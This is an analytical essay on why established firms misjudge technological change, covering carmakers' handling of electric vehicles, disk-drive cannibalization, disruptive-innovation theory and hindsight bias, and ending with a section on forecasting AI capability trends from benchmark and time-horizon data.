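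### Carmakers that wanted a slow change

Carmakers also had good reasons to want the change to come slowly. They made their money from petrol and diesel cars, and every year of delay postponed the cost of new factories. Geels and colleagues studied carmakers in the United States, Germany and Japan from the 1970s to 2025 and found that all of them resisted at some point, though in different ways.

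American carmakers openly fought electrification. GM and Ford knew about climate change from their own research, which they largely suppressed. Both joined the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that attacked climate science. Carmakers also challenged California's rules in court and drew customers' and regulators' attention to the short range, high price and lack of chargers that made early electric cars unattractive.

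German carmakers preferred to work through politicians. In 2012, when the European Union was discussing tighter emission limits, the German chancellor telephoned to ask for a delay, and Germany eventually obtained easier terms. Later the industry campaigned successfully to let combustion engines running on "climate-neutral" synthetic fuels stay on sale after 2035, when the EU had planned to require every new car to be zero-emission.

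At first, the Japanese carmakers Toyota and Honda lobbied to soften California's rules, but they accepted the general direction and saw a chance to beat foreign rivals with hybrids. After 2009, when Mitsubishi and Nissan launched mass-market battery cars, Toyota and the industry's associations began to resist fiercely. Toyota resisted because it now had a profitable hybrid business to protect from battery cars, not because its skill in electric technology had declined.

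This is hard to explain as misperception alone. A company that simply didn't expect battery cars to succeed would have little reason to campaign against them. Geels and colleagues also found that carmakers later stopped opposing electrification itself and instead opposed its speed, while investing in it themselves. This is consistent with companies expecting the change and wanting to control when it happened.

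It is as hard here as it was at Polaroid, though, to separate what managers believed from what served their company's interests, because public statements and lobbying records cannot show what they privately expected. Lobbying can also make a mistaken forecast come true, since a carmaker that predicts slow sales of electric cars and then helps to weaken the sales targets is more likely to get slow sales. Geels and colleagues also set out to study resistance, and they judged by eye how well each history fitted their model, although they say they paid special attention to where it did not fit.

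### Whether newcomers would take over the industry

Some people outside the car companies expected far too much disruption. *Revisiting Disruption* (MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae, 2024) reports that many analysts believed electric cars would be modular, as digital cameras had been. They therefore expected new firms to enter easily, battery makers to take much of the profit, and the old carmakers to lose control. Investors believed this too, and high share prices gave loss-making newcomers the money to keep going.

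MacDuffie and colleagues argue that little of this has happened. Cars are heavy, fast and dangerous, and they travel on public roads. Their parts affect one another, regulators hold carmakers responsible for them, and new technology usually needs long testing before it goes into a car. Established carmakers can therefore absorb much of the innovation by buying newcomers, forming alliances with them or replacing their own suppliers.

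The argument is a useful correction. As at Kodak, forecasting the change was different from surviving it, and an old carmaker could be late and still do well. MacDuffie and colleagues drew on eight years of workshops and interviews, but they acknowledge that their informants were overwhelmingly American and European and included few or no Chinese views.

That is a serious gap, since China is where established carmakers face their strongest new competitors. Plug-in cars made up 48 per cent of sales there in 2024, compared with about 10 per cent in the United States. Some Chinese makers had never built a petrol car, so they had no engine factories to protect. In October 2025 several German carmakers reported falling sales in China, where customers preferred cheaper local electric cars.

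Murmann argues in an essay on electric vehicles that an established company's chances depend partly on how quickly newcomers learn to produce at scale. The slow testing and regulation that MacDuffie and colleagues emphasize give an established carmaker time to adapt, but a newcomer like BYD, the Chinese maker of batteries and cars, can use the same years to learn to build millions of vehicles. The word "disruption" may overstate what Detroit faced in 2024 but fairly describe what German companies faced in China a year later.

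### Too early in America, too late in China

After 2015 the established carmakers made large promises about electric cars. Volkswagen, which regulators had just caught cheating on diesel emission tests, announced that it would spend more than €20 billion on them by 2030. GM planned to offer 20 battery-powered models by 2023, and Daimler promised to go fully electric by 2030. Under President Biden the American government set a non-binding target for electric cars to make up 50 per cent of sales by 2030, and offered large subsidies to buyers and factories. By 2024 companies claimed to be investing $250 billion in making electric vehicles in North America.

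Then American policy changed. In January 2025 President Trump signed orders reversing many of Biden's measures. A law passed in July went further, and the $7,500 tax credit for electric cars ended in September. Late that month Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said he would not be surprised if electric cars fell to 5 per cent of American sales. Carmakers delayed or cancelled several models, including large electric pickups from Ram and Ford, and scaled back planned factories.

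Decisions like these led to the write-downs of more than $70 billion. The write-downs are the best evidence that carmakers can overestimate a new technology's sales as well as underestimate them, but they are a poor measure of how wrong the forecasts were. Large idle factories are expensive, and on the substitution curve a small error about pace produces a much larger one about sales, so a company could lose billions after getting the doubling time wrong by six months.

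Some of the same companies were losing ground to electric cars elsewhere. When Volkswagen announced in late 2024 that it was in deep crisis, its chief executive cited new competitors, and an employee representative blamed managers for failing to produce affordable electric cars in time. A global carmaker has to judge each large market separately, and it can move to electric cars years too early in one and years too late in another, even with the same batteries.

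### Misjudged technology or misjudged politics

Buyers in China took up electric cars in large numbers, so batteries were evidently good enough for a mass market if the price was right and the government supportive. This suggests that carmakers had not misjudged the technology itself. The cutbacks in America also came after the change of policy. Geels and colleagues report that in 2025 American carmakers were slowing their electric plans without abandoning them, because they still expected costs to fall and foreign electric cars to arrive eventually.

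The pace the government had hoped for was not extreme either. Going from 10 per cent of sales in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2030 would have required the odds to double a little more often than every two years. In Germany they had doubled about every nine months between 2019 and 2022. The American target was fragile because it depended on the government continuing to support it.

The first Trump administration dismantled many environmental rules between 2017 and 2021, so a company planning a factory in 2022 knew that an election could undo the policy it was relying on. Whether it was wrong to build anyway depends on how likely it thought the policy was to survive. Suppose a factory costs $5 billion, and will earn back $8 billion if the subsidies survive and $1 billion if they don't. Ignoring interest, the company should build it only if it thinks the subsidies have more than a 57 per cent chance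 of surviving. A company that had good reasons to put the chance at 70 per cent could have judged well and still lost $4 billion.

Carmakers were partly responsible too. American companies had come to depend on large pickups and other light trucks, which are hard to electrify, and they chose to develop electric versions of some of the biggest. That judgement about products and customers could have gone wrong under any president. The industry had also lobbied against rules that would have supported demand for electric cars. In 2023 an association that said it represented the makers of 97 per cent of the cars sold in the United States opposed the government's proposed emission rules as too costly and too fast, while some of its members were building factories that depended on those rules.

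In Europe too, carmakers have had to guess what governments will do. Lütkehaus and Hoppmann interviewed 12 people at nine carmakers, and 16 outside experts, about the EU's decision to end sales of new combustion-engine cars in 2035. They conclude that the ban helped companies overcome several kinds of inertia, as long as people believed in it. A fixed date, unlike a forecast, gives suppliers, investors and charger builders the same year to plan for. That advantage disappears if companies expect governments to postpone the date.

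In a survey completed in late 2025, German managers said their government's will to support electric cars had peaked in March 2022, when Tesla opened a factory near Berlin, and had dropped sharply in November 2023, when a budget crisis led to sudden funding cuts. Fraunhofer ISI, the research institute that ran the survey with the University of Sussex, says the government's credibility was still low and was decisive for companies' willingness to invest.

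The same survey suggests the industry was more divided than its lobbying implied. Clean Energy Wire reports that 61 per cent of the 74 managers' firms were moving quickly towards electric cars, while 39 per cent were "slow transformers". The researchers warned that weakening the ban would punish the firms best placed to compete. The sample is small, and people who answer such surveys may be unusually interested in the subject. But if the figures are roughly right, a government that listened to the loudest companies would underestimate how ready the others were.

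### Money without new habits

A threat can lead a company to change what it spends money on without changing how it works. In a 2005 study of newspapers facing the internet, Clark Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what a company invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses the investment. Newspapers began to spend seriously on digital publishing once managers saw it as a threat, but the sense of threat also made managers hold more tightly to established routines. For example, a newspaper might pay for a large website and then run it like a printed paper.

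Gilbert returned to the problem in *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* (2006), a long-term study of one newspaper organization. He concluded that if a company puts the new business in a separate unit, senior managers can go on seeing a threat and providing money, while the people in the unit can see an opportunity and experiment.

Later research supports only part of this. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* describes how Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors repeated the work with German booksellers and European mobile-phone companies. They found that managers who expected a loss released money only when they felt a medium amount of control. Managers who expected a gain could also release money if they felt in control, which contradicts Gilbert's view that a threat is necessary.

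Carmakers fit Gilbert's account of how threats prompt companies to spend fairly well. Volkswagen made its large commitment straight after the diesel scandal, and other companies increased their spending as Tesla and the Chinese makers grew. However, fines for missing emission targets and subsidies for factories would have encouraged the same spending even if managers' views had not changed. Toyota is a clear exception. It treated California's rules and the international climate negotiations as a business opportunity and invested early in hybrids without first feeling threatened, as the later research would predict.

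There is less evidence about routines. A company that makes an electric version of a huge pickup, or an electric car too expensive for most buyers, seems to be following its old routines. It could also have made a sensible calculation, since batteries were costly and buyers of large, expensive cars could best afford them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how carmakers set prices, chose suppliers and approved designs before and after they began to feel threatened.

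A separate unit doesn't guarantee success either. In 1999 Ford bought TH!NK, a Norwegian maker of small electric cars, and put it in a new mobility division. Ford sold TH!NK four years later while cutting back on side businesses.

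## How much of incumbent failure cognition explains

Polaroid and Kodak made good profits from film, as Toyota did from hybrids, and in each case a new product threatened those profits. A company in this position can have sound reasons to delay even if its managers understand the new technology perfectly. Economists explain the delay by the profits the company would lose, and Christensen explained it by the customers the company already serves. If either explanation covers most cases, more accurate beliefs about the technology would have saved few companies.

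### A product that replaces your own

When a firm's new product takes sales from its old one, economists call it cannibalization. The same invention is worth more to a newcomer, which has no old product to lose. Kenneth Arrow described this "replacement effect" in 1962.

Suppose a new product would cost $60 million to develop and would earn $80 million, but would take $50 million from the profits of an incumbent's old product. A newcomer would gain $20 million by launching it, while the incumbent would lose $30 million. The incumbent should therefore wait, and its managers can decide to do so without misjudging anything.

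The answer changes if a newcomer is about to launch the product. The incumbent will then lose the $50 million whatever it does, and it can gain $20 million by launching first, provided this keeps the newcomer out. Economists call this preemption. If the newcomer has already launched and the two firms would split the $80 million, the incumbent would spend $60 million to earn $40 million, so it should not launch.

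So the same company should wait, hurry or give up, depending on what its rivals do. Because managers have to guess what rivals will do, their beliefs matter even in a purely economic account. Film's higher margin was a good reason for Polaroid to hold back its digital camera only if people would keep buying film in the meantime.

### Disk drives from 1981 to 1998

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) measured these forces among hard disk drive makers. The industry moved to smaller disks several times, and only about half of the firms making one size ever made the next. Those that did so made the move about two years later than the newcomers.

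An earlier draft, Igami (2013), sets out the method in detail. Igami used a trade publication's yearly records of the world's drive makers to study the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks in desktop computers. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, then used that estimate to work out how much a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, he estimated the development costs that best explained why each firm launched the new drive, waited or quit when it did.

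He then used the model to rerun the industry's history with every incumbent split into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones, so that neither risked cannibalizing its own sales. This greatly reduced the incumbents' lag behind newcomers. In the published version, cannibalization explains at least 57 per cent of that gap (the draft's estimate was 51 per cent).

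Preemption narrowed the gap. In the draft, it would have been 59 per cent wider if firms had ignored how their own launches affected rivals. The model also reproduces when incumbents gave up on adopting the new drive. Their yearly chance of adopting it peaked at 37 per cent around 1988, then fell to 1 per cent because about a dozen firms were already making it.

Igami suggests that a good part of what researchers had called organizational inertia may be cannibalization. But he can't rule out mistaken beliefs, because he assumed that firms foresee demand and costs perfectly and correctly predict how their rivals will behave, apart from random variation in costs.

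Igami's estimates do bear indirectly on beliefs. If old ways of thinking had delayed incumbents for longer than profits justified, the delay would have appeared in his model as a high cost of innovating. The estimated cost for incumbents was less than half that for newcomers. But the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and Igami thinks newcomers may have been better at innovating. He could not calculate standard errors for these costs either, so the estimates are only weak evidence against the cognitive account.

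One would also expect economics to matter more than beliefs in the disk drive industry, because drive makers widely shared a roadmap of future product standards and so all knew roughly what was coming. Kasper's engineers had no such roadmap for the proximity aligner.

Delay does not always end in failure. *Disruptive Timing*, a later theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which an incumbent that cannot respond at first can switch later and coexist with the newcomer. Before the switch, an observer would probably call that company complacent.

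### Christensen's theory

Christensen proposed his theory partly as an alternative to explanations based on managers' thinking. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) recount in *Disruptive Innovation* that the prevailing explanations at the time blamed complex technology, faulty managerial cognition and organizational inertia. Christensen argued instead that good management itself led firms to fail, an explanation Lucas and Goh later applied to Kodak.

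In his account, companies improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, until many customers are paying for more than they can use. A newcomer then offers something worse by the usual standards but cheaper, smaller or more convenient. The incumbent's best customers don't want it. Any project at the incumbent to build a similar product has to compete for money with improvements those customers are asking for, and it loses, even when senior managers have said they want to enter the new market. The newcomer's product improves and takes over the lower end of the market. The incumbent retreats towards its most demanding customers, where margins are higher, and eventually has no higher end of the market left to retreat to.

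Managers could see all of this happening and still make the same choices. Christensen's incumbents hold back because their existing customers don't want the new product yet. This differs from Igami's mechanism, cannibalization, in which a firm holds back because those customers would buy the new product instead of the old one.

Christensen's main evidence came from disk drives too. *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory* (Konno, 2026) reports that he counted 116 new technologies in the industry. Established firms introduced all 111 that improved drives by the usual measures. Newcomers introduced the other five, which were smaller drives with less capacity, and no leading incumbent kept its position afterwards. The contrast is striking, but it depends on five events in one industry. Konno examined 149 works on the theory and found that researchers still disagree on how to define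 disruptive innovation, which makes it easy to apply the label to a case once the outcome is known.

### Seventy-seven cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked the theory of disruptive innovation against its own examples in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They collected 77 cases from two of Christensen's books, the second written with Michael Raynor, and asked 79 experts about them. They mentioned disruptive innovation only at the end of each interview, to avoid leading the experts.

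| Element of the theory | Cases that fitted, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements outran what customers could use | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered because of the newcomer | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The seven cases that fitted all four elements included Amazon and Salesforce. If the elements were unrelated, four or five of the 77 cases would have combined them by chance, so seven is weak evidence of a pattern.

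Most of the problems with Christensen's theory come from its claim that companies give customers more than they need. When asked whether surgery had done this before keyhole techniques arrived, one doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" This objection damages Christensen's theory more than the cognitive account, because managers can misread a rival whether or not customers are overserved.

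The other answers set rough limits on how much managers' judgement could explain. The experts judged that incumbents could not have responded in 30 of the 77 cases, so seeing the threat more clearly would have helped them only to leave in good time. National post offices, for example, had neither the skills nor the freedom to compete with AOL in email. In between 18 and 47 cases, incumbents could have responded but floundered. Those are the cases that either faulty cognition or loyalty to existing customers might explain.

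King and Baatartogtokh also found causes that had little to do with anyone's judgement at the time. American steel companies had promised pensions and health care that they could not afford once the trade barriers protecting them fell. In at least 40 per cent of cases, economies of scale had grown, leaving room for fewer firms. In at least 30 per cent, newcomers outnumbered incumbents. If five incumbents and 95 newcomers each try a different approach to an online business, and only one approach works, a newcomer will win 95 per cent of the time even if the incumbents choose just as well.

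The experts did describe some managers who got it wrong. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed a rival's boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. According to a historian of the industry, they later admitted they had "really screwed up". But the director of a research programme on strategy said that most managers' choices suited their companies' abilities, and that weaker firms often did best to take what profit they could from a declining market.

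### The defenders' reply

Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere replied in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, which collects his response and those of Martin Bienenstock and Ezra Zuckerman. He counted more than 40 articles that had already tested or challenged the theory. He also objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries.

The complaint about experts has some force. When experts on a case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh sided with the theory, but for some cases they had asked only one expert. More experts would probably have produced more matches. But *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the survey, points out that drawing the cases from the theory's own examples made a supportive result more likely. Adding further elements could only reduce the number of cases that fit them all.

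Christensen and colleagues also defend the theory by arguing that it can predict outcomes. In 2004 Christensen and his co-authors forecast what would happen in six industries and were right about four. If each forecast was a simple yes or no, random guessing would do at least that well about a third of the time. In a better test by Raynor, researchers who didn't know the results used the theory to predict which of 48 new businesses inside Intel would survive, and they did better than chance. Business students also predicted the survivors more accurately after basic instruction in the theory. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of disruption.

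The theory has also misled its author, since an incumbent who dismisses a new product may simply know the market. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that companies ignoring 1.8-inch disk drives were repeating an old mistake. When a marketing executive at a drive maker disagreed in print, they replied that he was making the error they had described. The executive was right, and manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives.

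Christensen and colleagues now accept that managers' beliefs also play a role, and they cite Gilbert's work on newspapers as a result the original theory did not predict.

### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who studies Kodak or Nokia today already knows what happened, and this knowledge changes how the evidence looks. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published his classic experiments on this effect in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

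Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been, judging only from the account. Some students also read a sentence giving one of the outcomes as the true one. Students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The Gurkhas in fact lost, but students told that they had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among students who were not told an outcome.

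He repeated this with a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by about 11 percentage points on average. The ending they read also changed which facts they considered important. Students rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after some sharp defeats at 5.8 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had won.

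Asking people to ignore what they know doesn't solve the problem. Fischhoff told another group the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not heard it, but they still overestimated how much they would have known.

Later attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication from 2021, with 890 people and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. The large 2021 replication supports the effect, but it may be less reliable than its fame suggests.

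Fischhoff also allowed that some of the change might be legitimate, since a surprising result can teach people something about how wars go. Similarly, Kodak's bankruptcy is some evidence that its managers made mistakes. But a reader who knows about it will probably give Sasson's 1975 camera more weight than anyone could reasonably have given it at the time, and give less to the other inventions Kodak's laboratories were showing management.

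### The firms nobody writes about

Even a historian with no hindsight bias would have trouble learning from famous failures alone. Suppose 200 incumbents face a new technology, and researchers know which kept their old frame and which revised it.

| | Failed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept the old frame** | 40 | 120 |
| **Revised the frame** | 10 | 30 |

Suppose that 50 of 200 firms fail, and that 80 per cent of both the failures and the survivors had kept their old frame. A quarter of the firms failed whichever frame they had, so the frame made no difference in this example. Someone who studied only the failures would find that 80 per cent had kept the old frame, and might well conclude that this caused them to fail.

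The failed firms would look the same even if the frame mattered a great deal. Suppose that only 40 of the survivors had kept their old frame and 110 had revised it. Half of the firms with the old frame would then have failed, against 8 per cent of the others. Researchers need data on the survivors to distinguish the two cases, because even a hundred more careful case studies of failed companies would be consistent with both.

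Books about successful companies have the opposite problem. The organizational scholar Denrell argues that companies with unsuccessful strategies either disappear or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). If a bold gamble ruins most firms that try it but makes a few very rich, people who study only the rich ones will recommend the gamble.

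Fujifilm shared Kodak's forecast and some of its products, so neither the forecast nor those products can explain why only Kodak went bankrupt. Companies that kept their old view of the business and did well from it are much harder to find in the literature than survivors like Fujifilm, because a business that carries on as before rarely attracts a case study.

### Backing the wrong new technology

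Case studies also tend to leave out companies that responded early to a discontinuity but chose the wrong successor. From the 1960s, for example, makers of flat-panel displays could work on plasma screens or liquid crystal displays (LCDs), and LCDs eventually won.

*Falling Flat* (Eggers, 2012) followed the flat-panel display industry from 1964 to 2003. Firms that had started with plasma later built up less technical knowledge of LCDs. Eggers argues that failure had changed their expectations of the industry and made them choose safer projects. Firms that backed both technologies were also slow to learn about LCDs. Owning related businesses, such as parts supply or finished-product sales, reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it.

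*Competing technologies and industry evolution* (Eggers, 2014) complicates the case for picking the winning technology early and the case for waiting until the winner is clear. Among firms that did bring LCDs to market, those that had first invested in plasma made better products than those that had backed LCDs from the start. The early LCD firms had committed to versions of the technology that did not become the standard, and they were reluctant to abandon them. Firms that waited until the contest was over also did worse than those that switched from plasma, probably because they had learned less about what customers wanted.

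The two results are compatible, because a company can know less about a technology and still choose a better version of it. Selection may also play a part. If only the more capable plasma firms managed to switch, their success is weak evidence of what the average plasma firm could have achieved.

IBM was one of the firms that switched, and beliefs played a clear role in its case. *Reversing course* (Eggers, 2015) used interviews and internal documents to study how IBM went from leading in plasma to leading in LCDs in the 1980s. IBM succeeded partly because its research organization combined central and local control, and partly because middle managers persuaded senior managers to think about the business rather than particular technical problems. Polaroid's digital group never persuaded its senior managers in a similar way, and Nokia's middle managers were often afraid to try. But IBM is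 a famous success, so the warning about selected cases applies to it as well.

### Claims about cognition that hold up

The best-supported claim is that managers' beliefs affect where a company searches and how quickly it invests. Kaplan's regressions on fibre optics support this claim, and the companies in them were not selected because they had failed.

Competent people can also examine a rival's product and misunderstand it, as Kasper's engineers did with Canon's aligner and the meatpackers did with boxed beef. Individual cases can show that this happens, but not how often.

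The evidence that such mistakes cause most incumbent failures is weak. Kodak's archives show that the company understood the central change and failed anyway, and in disk drives cannibalization explains more than half of the incumbents' lag. None of these studies estimates the share explained by beliefs. The write-downs on electric cars and the experience of early LCD firms also suggest that a firm would not necessarily do better by believing more strongly in the new technology.

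Managers' beliefs probably matter most when the economics are unclear. Drive makers knew which disk size was coming and could estimate its effect on their profits, so their decisions depended less on how they framed the change. Polaroid had to guess what kind of business digital photography would be, and its managers based that guess on their assumptions about film.

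## Whether AI capabilities jump, and how well people have forecast them

Disk drive makers knew from a roadmap which size was coming next. People who try to anticipate AI mostly have trend lines through scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and they disagree about how far to trust those trends. If capabilities follow a fairly steady curve, a government or lab that misjudges them has probably misread evidence it already had. But if capabilities can jump well above the curve, even one that reads the evidence correctly could get almost no warning.

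### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for sudden advances in order to judge how likely AI is to make one. It measured each advance in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − value expected on the old trend) ÷ old yearly rate

AI Impacts (2015) measures a technological jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so an advance of a given size counts as a smaller jump in a field that is already moving fast, as AI is. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at 106 knots, when the fastest liners managed about 26. This counts as a jump of 351 years, which implies that ships had been gaining a little over 0.2 knots a year. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile could cross at about 10,000 knots. It added more than a hundred times as much speed as the bomber had, but it counts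 as a jump of only about 500 years because aircraft had been getting faster so quickly.

Large jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and another five that added between ten and a hundred years (Grace 2020). These figures probably overstate how often jumps happen, because the investigation mostly looked at cases that seemed likely to contain one. The count also depends on the shape of the trend line. The size of British warships shows 17 jumps if one expects linear or exponential growth, but these no longer stand out if one fits a curve that steepens over time to the same data.

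The same calculation works for AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert five hours, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was about twelve hours, an increase of 1.26 doublings. According to METR, the evaluation group that makes these measurements, this task length had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, or every 197 days over the whole period covered by METR (2026). At the faster rate, 1.26 doublings would take 165 days. The models were released only about 76 days apart, so Opus 4.6 was roughly three months ahead of trend.

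The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the model anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than thirteen months ahead. Even the top of that range falls far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. But ten years is a standard for technologies such as ships and bridges. In AI, a jump of even one year would disrupt a safety plan, because the models it was written for would arrive a year early.

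### How steady improvement can look sudden

If a task has 50 steps and all of them have to go right, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the task with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete the task 61 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only the final scores would say that the model had suddenly learned to do the task, although its success rate on each step rose by just four percentage points.

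| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

The middle column barely changes at first, then rises sharply and levels off near the top. The last column grows roughly in proportion as errors become rarer, without a sudden change. Real models can correct mistakes, so they don't follow the formula exactly, but the general pattern holds for most long tasks.

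Researchers argued about this effect under the name "emergent abilities", which Jason Wei and colleagues defined in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, where models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

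Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. A test that accepts only the exact answer to a long sum gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests had appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

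The jumps still matter even if their argument is right. An accountant can't use a total with only most of its digits right, so the model did become useful rather suddenly. The smoother score can serve as a warning, but only to someone who knows how high it has to go before the model becomes useful.

More recent evidence mostly favours the smooth account. Companies greatly scaled up training in 2025, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ryan Greenblatt had thought this might bring very fast progress, but in August he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI was improving somewhat faster than before, without "any very large jumps".

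A steady trend can still surprise people who take the scores at face value. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that he had not fully appreciated how to read low scores when he made his own forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model that has doubled a tiny score may be close to reaching a respectable one.

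### What METR's time horizons show

METR tries to avoid the problem of all-or-nothing tests by asking how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

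chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. Most models finish much faster than a person would.

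A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's first paper on the subject, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached six hours by November 2026. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the actual figure at about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. Greenblatt estimated that the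 doubling time fell gradually, from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

The trend became steeper, and it would be hard to attribute the change to any single model. After a one-off jump, planners would need to adjust only once because the old growth rate would still hold, but when the trend itself steepens, forecasts that assume the old rate are too low by a growing amount.

The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. By May 2026, METR had warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI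 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimate of any individual time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate might also be affected if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which he could not test.

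A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all the same difficulty for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. Both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart. Part of the apparently very rapid progress on short tasks may have come from measuring difficulty in human time.

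Extrapolating the curve to months or years is even riskier. METR (2026) noted in January that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months requires collaboration. A three-year time horizon therefore has no clear meaning yet.

### Recent surprises and their trends

The clearest recent jump seems to be on ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation that puts AI models into unfamiliar puzzle environments. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Assuming a starting score of 1 per cent, the odds of success rose more than 230-fold in eight months.

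It is impossible to say whether this was off trend, because the test was new. AI Impacts' method divides by an earlier yearly rate of progress, which a new test doesn't have. Designers of hard benchmarks also choose problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero almost by design and can only rise. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the choice of setup alone made a difference of 30 points.

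The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, gives some idea of whether one model has leapt ahead of the rest. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version, took the lead with a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It set a record in mathematics but was behind Fable 5.1 in software. This was an ordinary step forward, though a headline about the mathematics score alone could have made it sound like a jump.

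Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, did follow a trend. The best score rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026, which was far above the forecasts but roughly on trend. Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. Many, including Todd himself, forecast a score about midway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

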